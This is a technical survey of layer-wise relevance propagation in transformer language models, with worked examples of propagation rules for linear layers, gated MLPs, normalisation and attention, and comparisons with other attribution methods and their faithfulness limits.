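# Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in Large Transformer Language Models: Faithfulness, Cost and Use in Safety Auditing

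## What relevance propagation does, and what it is compared with

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. It treats the output score as a fixed quantity of "relevance" and passes it backward, layer by layer, until each internal component and each part of the input has a share. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, where the shares form a heatmap over the pixels. Researchers later adapted it to the transformer, the architecture of today's large language models, where the shares are assigned to the words of a prompt and to the neurons and attention heads inside the model.

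Arora, Acharya and colleagues note in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) that language models do a great deal of computation that never appears in the text they produce. One reason to find out which parts of that computation caused an output is to audit the model's alignment. LRP is one of several methods for finding those parts. It is attractive because it takes little computation, scoring every part with one forward pass and one backward pass, though this does not show that the scores are correct.

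### One prompt and one predicted token

A language model should complete the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To explain that answer, we can ask which words in the prompt mattered and which parts of the model turned them into "Rome". Answering either question requires some knowledge of the model's structure.

A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a vector. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other positions. It compares a "query" vector at the current position with "key" vectors at earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and adds a weighted average of "value" vectors from those positions. This is how information about the Colosseum can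 reach the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The other block, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. In many recent models the MLP is gated: it computes two lists of numbers from the same vector and multiplies them entry by entry, so one list scales the other. A normalisation step rescales the vector by a measure of its size, usually before each block.

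At the end the model compares its final vector at the last position with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. In the notation of Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, the score of token $w$ is

$$\text{logit}_w = x_T^L \cdot U_w$$

where $x_T^L$ is the final vector at position $T$ after $L$ layers and $U_w$ is the output vector for $w$. These scores are the logits, and the model turns them into probabilities only afterwards. LRP usually distributes the logit of the predicted token, here "Rome". An analyst can also distribute a difference between two logits, say "Rome" minus "Paris", and that changes the question. The words "is in" presumably raise the score of every city, so they could count for a lot in an explanation of "Rome" and for very little in an explanation of "Rome rather than Paris".

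### Passing the score backward

Bach and colleagues define LRP by a constraint. If $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of component $i$ in layer $l$, then the total must be the same in every layer:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output score and layer 1 is the input. This property is called conservation. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the output and negative relevance as evidence against it.

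The constraint does not yet say who gets what. For that each type of layer needs a propagation rule, a formula by which it passes relevance from its outputs to its inputs. The basic rule of Bach and colleagues splits the relevance of a neuron in proportion to what each input contributed to it on the way forward. If input $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, it receives

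$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}} \, R_j$$

and its own relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output illustrates the rule. Let the inputs be $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the hidden units $h_1 = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and the output $f = 3h_1 + 2h_2$. Then $h_1 = 4$, $h_2 = -1$ and $f = 12 - 2 = 10$. The backward pass splits the output's relevance of 10 into 12 for $h_1$ and −2 for $h_2$. Each input supplied half of $h_1$, so each receives 6 from it. The inputs contributed 1 and −2 to $h_2$, which sum to −1, so the rule divides its relevance of −2 into 2 for $x_1$ and −4 for $x_2$.

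| | through $h_1$ | through $h_2$ | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| $x_2$ | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| total | 12 | −2 | 10 |

The two layers simplify to $f = 8x_1 + x_2$, and with these inputs the two terms are 8 and 2, which matches the answer.

Many layers add constants, called biases, which take a share of the relevance. Arras and colleagues point out that the token scores add up exactly to the logit only if all biases are zero, which provides a useful test of an implementation. When the denominator in the rule comes close to zero, the shares can grow without limit, so Bach and colleagues add a small stabilising number, which also absorbs some relevance. Multiplication is a larger problem for language models. Attention weights, gates and normalisation factors all depend on the input, and they multiply other quantities that also depend on it. The proportional rule divides relevance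 among the terms of a sum but doesn't specify how to divide it among the factors of a product, and the transformer versions of LRP differ mostly in how they handle those products.

### The methods it competes with

On the small linear network above, the input-attribution methods below all return 8 and 2, as LRP does, if zero represents the absence of an input. On a nonlinear network, the results differ between methods, and each method measures something somewhat different.

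Gradient × input multiplies each input value by the output's local rate of change with respect to it, $x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$. Since a token is represented by a vector, its score is the dot product of that vector with its gradient. The method requires one forward and one backward pass. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a very small change, so, as Arras and colleagues stress, it explains the logit's derivative, not the logit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with the one-variable function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore zero, and the only input gets no credit even though the output is higher than at $x = 0$.

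Their remedy was integrated gradients (IG). The analyst picks a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of a signal, moves in a straight line from it to the real input, and averages the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the full credit of 1. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the change in output between the baseline and the actual input. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it is closely related to conservation. IG takes more computation, by their account usually 20 to 300 gradient computations and up to 1,000 for a translation model. It also depends on the baseline. For text they recommend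 the all-zero embedding, which corresponds to no actual text. Arras and colleagues left IG out of their comparison partly because an analyst has no criterion for tuning such choices without a known right answer.

Leave-one-out does without gradients and simply removes something. For a response $R$ to a question $Q$ with a context $C$ made of several sources, *AttriBoT* (2024) defines the score of source $s_i$ as

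$$\log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

which takes one forward pass for the full context and one more for each source. At the level of single tokens the bill grows with the length of the prompt, though perhaps not forever: Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that under a stability assumption the number of model evaluations needed to estimate every leave-one-out value depends on the accuracy wanted and not on the number of tokens. The question here is the plainest of all, whether the output would have changed if this piece had been missing. Even so, a piece can matter and fail the test. If a prompt states twice that the Colosseum is in Rome, deleting either statement may change nothing.

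Activation patching changes activations inside the model. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with the saved one, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" toward "Paris". A shift means that the activation carries information that differs between the two prompts. The method does not detect parts of the model that treat both prompts alike, such as those that make the answer a city. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains such techniques to non-experts, uses a similar example with the Eiffel Tower and counts three forward passes: one for each prompt and one for the patched run.

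Researchers often judge less compute-intensive methods against patching because it is a real intervention. This standard is awkward because the result can depend on the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish putting a clean activation into a corrupted run, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, from putting a corrupted activation into a clean run, which tests whether it is necessary. If the behaviour needs two components, restoring only one has no effect, while corrupting either one disrupts it. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, while corrupting only one has no effect. Language models do contain this kind of redundancy. When an experimenter disables certain attention heads, backup heads take over part of their job, and one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite found that the backups made up for about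 70% of the lost effect. Patching also needs a separate forward pass for every component, and Arora and colleagues add that a complete account would have to cover every combination of $n$ components, which means $2^n$ passes.

Perturbation curves grade explanations rather than produce them. The tester removes pieces of the input in order of their assigned relevance and records the model's output score after each removal. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, ran this test on images in both orders. If the explanation is good, the score should fall quickly when the most relevant regions are removed first and stay high for longer when the least relevant are removed first. The area between the two curves measures the explanation's quality. Sundararajan and colleagues fairly objected to tests of this kind because an image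 with parts removed is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop for that reason alone. The same objection applies to a prompt with half its words missing.

### Why the right total is not enough

A heatmap can be misleading even if its numbers add up to the logit. Bach and colleagues warned of this in the paper that introduced the method, using a rule for a linear classifier that distributes the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The rule conserves relevance but gives every input the same sign as the prediction. Applied to the hidden units of the worked example, whose contributions were 12 and −2, it would assign about 8.6 and 1.4. The sum is still 10, but a unit that lowered the output now appears to have raised it.

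That rule is perverse and nobody would use it, but sensible rules have problems too. If the hidden units in the example pass on only positive values, as a ReLU does, then $h_2$ is 0, the output is 12, and LRP gives 6 to each input. Gradient × input and IG with a zero baseline give the same scores. Deleting $x_1$ does lower the output by 6, but deleting $x_2$ lowers it by only 4, because $x_2$ was keeping the input to $h_2$ below zero. Without $x_2$, $h_2$ rises to 1 and adds 2 to the output. The scores are a defensible way to divide the output of 12, but they overstate the effect of deleting $x_2$.

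Sundararajan and colleagues found a different weakness. They built two small networks that give the same output for every input but arrange the arithmetic differently, and LRP gave the inputs different scores in the two. This is a defect for a heatmap over tokens, since the same function ought to have the same explanation. It seems less damaging when the analyst wants to know which internal components produced the output, because the analyst is then trying to learn how the network arranges the arithmetic.

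*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves the most general negative result. It covers methods that are complete, in the sense above, and linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. When the model class is as rich as ordinary neural networks, a user who sees only these methods' scores cannot in general do better than random guessing about how the model responds when a feature changes. A positive score does not imply that increasing the feature increases the output, nor does a zero score imply that the model ignores it. The paper mentions a clinical trials study that made the second inference, concluding from near-zero scores that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival.

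The theorem covers IG and SHAP, a method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features. The proof does not directly extend to LRP, which distributes the output itself and has no baseline. But LRP is still open to the criticism behind the theorem, that requiring scores to add up to something meaningful has little to do with what the model would do on a different input. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), who develop LRP, accept this point in *AttnLRP*. They write that many decompositions satisfy conservation, and that a faithful one must also approximate the original function as closely as possible. How closely a given rule does so has to be tested by experiment.

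### Three things "scale" can mean

Claims that LRP scales to large language models tend to run together three things that need different evidence.

One kind of evidence is that the computation runs on a large model in acceptable time and memory. LRP has an advantage here because interventions need a forward pass for each component, whereas the transformer versions of LRP modify the ordinary backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues estimate that their version takes about as much computation as a single backward pass. Their tests included Mixtral 8x7b, a mixture-of-experts model whose router sends each token to a few of many parallel subnetworks. Such evidence shows that the method is practical to run, but a successful run produces relevance scores whether or not they are meaningful.

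Whether LRP attributions stay faithful as models grow, meaning that they agree with what the model does under intervention, is an empirical question. They may become less faithful, because gradients are noisier in deep networks and LRP works through a modified gradient. The answer also depends on the test used, since scores can match leave-one-out results but not patching results, or do well on perturbation curves and badly on both of the other tests. These checks need more compute as models grow, so LRP is hardest to verify in the largest models, where its low compute requirement is most attractive.

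An audit conclusion requires still more. LRP explains one score on one prompt, but an auditor usually wants to make a claim about a behaviour, for example that a model refuses dangerous requests for the right reason or takes no account of a user's nationality. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses LRP to estimate the results of patching. Its experiments used small and medium-sized open models, prompt pairs prepared in advance and outcomes that a single token could measure. It leaves free-form text and cases with no obvious contrasting prompt to future work, though an auditor often has to deal with both. Bilodeau and colleagues would have the auditor fix the exact question first. They argue that running the model many times on altered inputs can then answer it better than many elaborate attribution methods.

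## Rules for linear layers, gated MLPs and normalisation

Gradient × input is a convenient starting point for choosing a transformer's propagation rules, because Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, write it as a propagation rule too. If a layer turns inputs $x_i$ into outputs $y_j$, the chain rule gives

$$R(x_i) = x_i \sum_j \frac{R(y_j)}{y_j} \, \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

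In a linear layer without biases, the derivative is the weight, which gives the proportional rule of the previous section. A network made only of such layers needs no other rule. Ali and colleagues checked the other parts of the transformer for places where the total relevance changes during the backward pass, and replaced the rule there. Most of the rules below come from this kind of check.

### Linear layers and their biases

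The ε-rule is the proportional rule with its stabilising number written out. If $z_j$ is the output of neuron $j$ before its activation function, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j$$

Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −4.99 to a neuron, so that $z_j = 0.01$, and the neuron has a relevance of 1. Without ε, the inputs receive relevances of 500 and −499. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they receive about 45.5 and −45.4. These values are less extreme, but they add up to only 0.09 because the stabiliser absorbs the rest. Achtibat and colleagues keep ε far smaller than $z_j$, so the loss is negligible.

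Such a case is rarer than it looks because, under gradient × input, relevance is an activation times a gradient. A neuron with a tiny output therefore normally has tiny relevance too, and the small numbers cancel. The shares become very large only if another rule has assigned substantial relevance to a neuron whose output is close to zero. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this problem to certain ways of handling biases.

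A bias is part of a neuron's output, so under the ε-rule it takes a proportional share of the relevance. Let two inputs contribute −3 and 1 to a neuron with a bias of 4. The output is 2, and let its relevance also be 2. There are three common treatments:

| Treatment of the bias | first input | second input | bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its share | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| The inputs divide its share equally | −1 | 3 | 0 |
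| The rule ignores it | 3 | −1 | 0 |

Ignoring the bias reverses both signs, because the inputs alone sum to −2 while the neuron's output is +2. Dividing the bias equally among the inputs, as Bach and colleagues did for one class of kernel classifiers, keeps all the relevance on the inputs. However, it also gives relevance to inputs whose value is zero, and the rule for the layer below then has to divide by zero. Letting the bias keep its share avoids both problems. Bach and colleagues treat the bias as an extra neuron with a constant activation of 1, so no relevance is lost, though some never reaches a token.

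The γ-rule is for noise. In deep networks gradients can change erratically between neighbouring inputs, and large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel make a heatmap hard to read. With $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ and $z_{ij}^+ = \max(0, z_{ij})$, the rule for a neuron with positive output is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{z_j + \gamma \sum_k z_{kj}^+} \, R_j$$

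and for a neuron with negative output it favours the negative contributions in the same way. The hidden units in the previous section's example contributed 12 and −2 to an output of 10. Setting $\gamma = 1$ changes their relevance to about 10.9 and −0.9, and as γ grows the scores approach 10 and 0. The total is right throughout, but the evidence against the output gradually disappears.

That trade can be worth making for images. When Achtibat and colleagues tested an older set of transformer rules on a vision transformer, the γ-rule raised the area between the two perturbation curves from 2.53 to 6.06. They found that γ has to be tuned to the model and the dataset. They saw no visible noise of this kind in language model attributions, so they used the ε-rule for those models.

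### Activation functions and gates

An activation function such as SiLU, which many gated MLPs use, has one input and one output. The identity rule passes all the relevance straight through:

$$R(x) = R(y)$$

This seems too obvious to need a rule, but gradient × input does not obey it. SiLU is $y = x \, \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, who adapted LRP to a family of sequence models called Mamba, derive the error:

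$$x \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = y \frac{\partial f}{\partial y} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial y} \, \sigma'(x) \, x^2$$

The last term is surplus and can be larger than the relevance itself. At $x = -2$ the output is about −0.24. If the rest of the network passes this value on unchanged, the relevance should be −0.24, but gradient × input gives +0.18. The curve slopes downward there, so the derivative has the opposite sign to the ratio $y/x$.

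Their remedy is freezing, which means treating a quantity that depends on the input as a constant during the backward pass while leaving the forward pass unchanged. With $\sigma(x)$ frozen, SiLU becomes multiplication by a fixed number and the surplus term vanishes. The rule replaces the local slope with the slope of the line from the origin to $(x, y)$. For a single activation function, this gives the same score as integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. The score measures what the neuron's input contributed relative to an input of zero, and it can be wrong about the effect of a small change.

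Gates need a further correction. When a layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, ordinary gradient × input gives each factor the full relevance of the product, and the total doubles. The half rule gives each factor half:

$$y = z_A z_B, \qquad R(z_A) = R(z_B) = \tfrac{1}{2} R(y)$$

Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split from Shapley values, the game-theoretic averages behind SHAP. If a missing factor is set to zero, the product is zero unless both factors are present, so each receives half the credit.

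A single gated neuron shows the effect. Its inputs are $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, its gate is $g = 2x_1 - 2x_2 = 2$, and the gated value is $u = x_1 + x_2 = 3$. Since $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, the output is $h = \text{SiLU}(g) \cdot u = g\,\sigma(g)\,u \approx 2 \times 0.88 \times 3 = 5.28$. We take this as the relevance to distribute.

With the half rule, $g$ and $u$ receive 2.64 each. The inputs contributed 4 and −2 to $g$, so its relevance splits into 5.28 and −2.64. They contributed 2 and 1 to $u$, whose relevance splits into 1.76 and 0.88. Adding the two routes gives 7.04 for $x_1$ and −1.76 for $x_2$. Other treatments give different results:

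| Treatment | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient × input | 16.60 | −4.78 | 11.82 |
| $\sigma$ frozen, no half rule | 14.08 | −3.52 | 10.56 |
| $\sigma$ frozen, half rule | 7.04 | −1.76 | 5.28 |
| Whole gate frozen | 3.52 | 1.76 | 5.28 |

Within this one neuron, the half rule halves every score and leaves the ranking of the inputs unchanged. Omitting the rule matters more over many layers, because relevance then doubles at each gated MLP it passes through. Ten gated MLPs in succession multiply it by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, while relevance that bypasses them through the residual stream keeps its size. Paths through many MLPs would then dominate the explanation purely because of this doubling.

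The last row of the table also has the right total, but it gives $x_2$ positive relevance. Deleting $x_1$ from this neuron would lower the output by about 5.5, but deleting $x_2$ would raise it by about 2.6 because $x_2$ was partly closing the gate. Freezing the whole gate leaves out this effect, whereas the half rule includes it and gets the sign right. *MambaLRP* discusses both options and uses the half rule because it preserves more of the gradient's direction. The half rule also did better in the paper's ablation experiment.

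*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the doubling with Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. If multiplying all inputs by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^k$, then the gradient × input scores add up to $k$ times the output. A linear layer has $k = 1$ and conserves relevance. A gated MLP whose $\sigma$ is frozen has $k = 2$, because both factors scale with the input. Normalisation has $k = 0$, so its scores add up to zero.

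### Why normalisation destroys the total

RMSNorm, the normalisation step in Llama and many other recent models, divides a vector by its root mean square. Leaving out a learned gain for each coordinate, a vector with $d$ entries becomes

$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d} \sum_k x_k^2 + \eta}$$

where $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling every entry of $x$ also doubles $r$, so apart from the effect of $\eta$ the output stays the same. The sum of the gradient × input scores measures how the output responds when the whole vector grows, and here it does not respond. The scores therefore sum to almost zero, whatever the later layers do with $y$.

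Take $x = (3, 4)$ and let the first normalised coordinate be the output. Then $r = \sqrt{12.5} \approx 3.536$ and $y_1 \approx 0.849$. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) gives the exact derivative of RMSNorm for any vector, which in this case reduces to

$$\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_1} = \frac{1}{r} - \frac{x_1^2}{2r^3} \approx 0.1810, \qquad \frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_2} = -\frac{x_1 x_2}{2r^3} \approx -0.1358$$

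Multiplying by the inputs gives about +0.543 for $x_1$ and −0.543 for $x_2$. The output is 0.849 and the explanation adds up to nothing.

LayerNorm, an older variant, also subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Ali and colleagues prove that under gradient × input

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\eta + \text{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 1 and the common setting $\eta = 10^{-6}$, about one millionth of the relevance remains. They call this relevance collapse. It affects every explanation of a logit, because the model normalises its final vector just before computing the logits. The total relevance for "Rome" would already be close to zero when it reached the last block, though individual coordinates could still have large scores of opposite sign.

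Ali and colleagues' fix is to freeze the denominator. The division then becomes multiplication by a constant, and the proportional rule applies. For RMSNorm each coordinate simply keeps its own relevance:

$$R(x_i) = R(y_i)$$

In the example, $x_1$ now receives $3 / 3.536 \approx 0.849$ and $x_2$ receives 0, so the total matches the output. LayerNorm works the same way, except that it also subtracts the mean, which mixes the coordinates. The proportional rule for linear layers handles that step.

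Achtibat and colleagues wanted a justification for what had been a heuristic. Their framework approximates each operation by a straight-line (first-order Taylor) expansion around a reference point, and then distributes relevance according to the linear terms. An expansion around the actual input brings back the collapse, since nearly all the relevance goes to the constant left over. They expand around zero instead. The derivative of $y_i$ with respect to another coordinate $x_k$ has $x_i$ as a factor, so at zero all these cross terms vanish and only the dependence of $y_i$ on $x_i$ remains:

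$$y_i \approx \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\eta}} + b_i$$

They then credit the leftover $b_i$ to $x_i$ as well, because $x_i$ is the only input still in the expression. All the relevance of $y_i$ therefore goes to $x_i$, which is the rule Ali and colleagues had proposed.

The derivation places the rule in the same framework as the others but does little to show that it is accurate. With $\eta = 10^{-6}$, the linear term for $x_1 = 3$ is 3,000, while the real output is 0.849. The remainder is therefore about −2,999 and includes the second coordinate's entire effect on the first. Assigning this remainder to $x_1$ is a choice, and Achtibat and colleagues themselves point to their experiments as the evidence that the simplification is faithful.

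This choice was still in use in 2026. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists DAVE, a vision transformer method from that year that holds the normalisation statistics fixed, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the identity mapping for both LayerNorm and RMSNorm.

### What a frozen denominator hides

Deleting $x_2$ from the vector $(3, 4)$ leaves $(3, 0)$ and raises the first normalised coordinate from 0.849 to 1.414. So $x_2$ lowered that coordinate by about 0.57, entirely by making the vector longer, but the frozen rule gives it a relevance of 0. The rule gives $x_1$ a relevance of 0.849, which is exactly how much deleting $x_1$ lowers the coordinate. In general, freezing keeps what a component adds in a particular direction and discards its effect on the scale of the whole vector.

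Some neurons work mainly through the normalisation scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which have large output weights but write almost entirely in directions that barely affect the logits. When such a neuron becomes more active, it lengthens the final vector, so LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together. This makes the model less confident but usually doesn't change its preferred token.

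To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron's activation to its average value and measured the change in the model's loss, once with LayerNorm's denominator free to change and once with it held fixed. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some cases, only a small fraction of the effect remained once the denominator was fixed. They found entropy neurons in several model families, in models as large as LLaMA2 7B. LRP with a frozen final denominator would give these neurons very little relevance, which is a serious omission when explaining why a model was so confident.

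The error occurs in attention heads as well as in unusual neurons. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, examined direct logit attribution, which multiplies a component's output by the frozen final scale and the output vector of a token. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared this estimate with the true direct effect, which they found by subtracting the head's output from the final vector and normalising again. Over 1,000 text sequences, the average error was 49% of the average size of the effect. The error was zero in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm.

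Part of this discrepancy comes from a form of self-repair. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final vector, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that, on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect, this rescaling offset around 30% of that effect on average. The measurements were noisy and the average caps extreme values, so the figure is rough. Because of this rescaling, an attribution with a frozen denominator can disagree with a deletion test even when it describes the head's own contribution correctly.

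The effect of this on attributions deeper in the model is less clear. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching for all components at once. They expected it to be more accurate in the model without LayerNorm, but it wasn't, and they conclude that other nonlinearities probably limit it. The test used ordinary gradients on one small model and one type of prompt, so it doesn't show how large the corresponding error is for LRP.

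### The rules as stop-gradients

Ali and colleagues noticed that freezing the right quantities and then computing ordinary gradient × input gives the same scores as these rules, so none of them requires a separate program for propagating relevance. Automatic differentiation libraries have an operation for this freezing, usually called "detach" or "stop-gradient", which returns a number unchanged but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant.

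For the half rule, the trick is to write the product as half of itself plus half of a detached copy. The value is the same, but only the first half carries a gradient. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list such a form for each nonlinear part of a transformer in *RelP*, and Arora, Wu and colleagues apply the same set to Llama 3. In PyTorch-like pseudocode, the parts covered here are:

```
def const(t):
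    return t.detach()              # same value, no gradient

def rmsnorm(x, gain, eta):
    r = sqrt(mean(x**2) + eta)
    return gain * x / const(r)     # normalisation rule

def silu(x):
    return x * const(sigmoid(x))   # identity rule

def gated_mlp(x):
    p = silu(W_gate @ x) * (W_up @ x)
    p = 0.5 * p + 0.5 * const(p)   # half rule
    return W_down @ p

e = embed(tokens)
logit = model(e)[last_position, target_token]
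relevance = sum_over_entries(e * gradient(logit, e))
```

The linear layers need no changes, because their ordinary gradient already implements the ε-rule with $\varepsilon = 0$. A nonzero ε or the γ-rule needs custom code for the backward pass. The attention block needs its own rule, and Ali and colleagues handle it by also detaching the attention weights. They report that the method runs at least as fast as gradient × input, and usually faster, because each detached quantity removes computation from the backward pass.

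The last line sums the entries of each token's vector to give one score per token. Multiplying any internal activation by its gradient from the same backward pass gives the relevance of that component. Comparing the sum of the token scores with the logit reveals a missing detach. *MambaLRP* reports this comparison for a Mamba model with 130 million parameters that classified film reviews. The sums were far from the output score under gradient × input and close to it under the new rules, with biases accounting for the remaining gap. Freezing the whole gate would also pass this check, even though it gave $x_2$ the wrong sign in the gated neuron above.

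## Rules for attention and the dispute over them

The attention block also multiplies quantities that depend on the input, but researchers disagree about how relevance should pass through it. At position $j$, an attention head computes

$$z_{ji} = \frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ji} = \frac{e^{z_{ji}}}{\sum_m e^{z_{jm}}}, \qquad o_j = \sum_i A_{ji} \, v_i$$

from the query $q_j$, the keys $k_i$ and the values $v_i$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax is the middle step, from the attention logits $z_{ji}$ to the weights. Attention logits are different from the logits of the next token.

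In the Colosseum prompt, a head at the last position might attend to "Colosseum" and copy information about it. An explanation can assign relevance only to the copied information, or also to the match between query and key that made the head attend there. CP-LRP, introduced by Ali and colleagues in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only to the values. AttnLRP, introduced by Achtibat and colleagues in 2024, also passes relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys.

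### Freezing the attention weights

Gradient × input does not conserve relevance in an attention head. Suppose that every token vector entering the head grows by 1%. The values grow by 1%, and the output would do the same if the weights stayed fixed. But each attention logit is a product of two token vectors, so it grows by about 2%, which makes the weights more uneven and changes the output again. Ali and colleagues show that gradient × input counts both effects. Leaving out the value projection for simplicity,

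$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(o_j) + 2 \sum_j \text{Cov}_j(z_j, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial o_j}$$

Here the vectors $x_i$ supply the keys and values, the vectors $x'_j$ supply the queries, and $\text{Cov}_j$ is a covariance that uses the attention weights of position $j$ as probabilities. The last term, the surplus, is rarely zero because the attention logits are computed from the same token vectors. It can make some heads count for too much and others for too little.

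With its weights frozen, the head is just a linear layer, and the proportional rule applies to each entry of the value vectors:

$$R(v_i) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} \, v_i}{\sum_m A_{jm} \, v_m} \, R(o_j)$$

CP-LRP assigns all the relevance to the values and none to the queries and keys. A token can still receive relevance through its value or through the residual stream, but not by directing attention. If a prompt lists the capitals of ten countries and then asks for the capital of Peru, the word "Peru" in the question may matter mainly because it makes a head attend to the right entry in the list, but CP-LRP assigns it no relevance for that effect.

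### Passing relevance through the softmax

Researchers applied LRP to attention before either set of rules existed. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used it to rank the heads of translation models. A few heads in each layer had far more relevance than the rest, and many had recognisable roles, such as attending to the neighbouring word. A separate pruning experiment supported the ranking, as heads with clear roles were the last to be removed. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model lowered its BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points.

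Early rules for the softmax were numerically unstable. Some passed the relevance of each attention weight unchanged to its logit, and others divided the constant part of the softmax equally among the logits. A logit of zero still produces a positive weight, so either rule can give that logit substantial relevance. This leads to the same division by zero as spreading a bias equally over the inputs. When Achtibat and colleagues tried both rules on a prompt about Mount Everest with Llama 2 7B, the relevances reached about $\pm 10^{15}$. With CP-LRP and AttnLRP, they stayed between −4 and 4.

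AttnLRP works backward from the head's output in three steps. It begins with the product of weights and values, where every output entry is a sum of terms $A_{ji} V_{ip}$. The proportional rule divides relevance among the terms, and the half rule then divides each term's share equally between its two factors:

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}} \, R(O_{jp}), \qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}} \, R(O_{jp})$$

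The softmax comes next. For a single query, call the attention logits $z_i$ and the weights $s_i$. Achtibat and colleagues replace the softmax with its first-order Taylor expansion around the actual logits, which requires its derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} s_i (1 - s_i) & \text{if } i = j \\ -s_i s_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The share that logit $i$ receives from weight $j$ is $z_i \, (\partial s_j / \partial z_i) \, R(s_j) / s_j$. This equals $z_i (1 - s_i) R(s_i)$ when $i = j$ and $-z_i s_i R(s_j)$ otherwise. Adding the shares gives

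$$R(z_i) = z_i \Big( R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j) \Big)$$

A positive logit therefore gets positive relevance if its token's share of the incoming relevance is larger than its share of the attention. Each attention logit is a sum of products, so the half rule applies again and splits the logit's relevance equally between the query and the key.

The softmax step does not conserve relevance, because the constant term in its Taylor expansion acts like a bias and absorbs the relevance that the logits do not receive. Ali and colleagues argued that such a term should receive no relevance. Achtibat and colleagues reply that a softmax over $N$ tokens gives each a weight of $1/N$ even when all the logits are zero, so part of every weight does not come from the logits.

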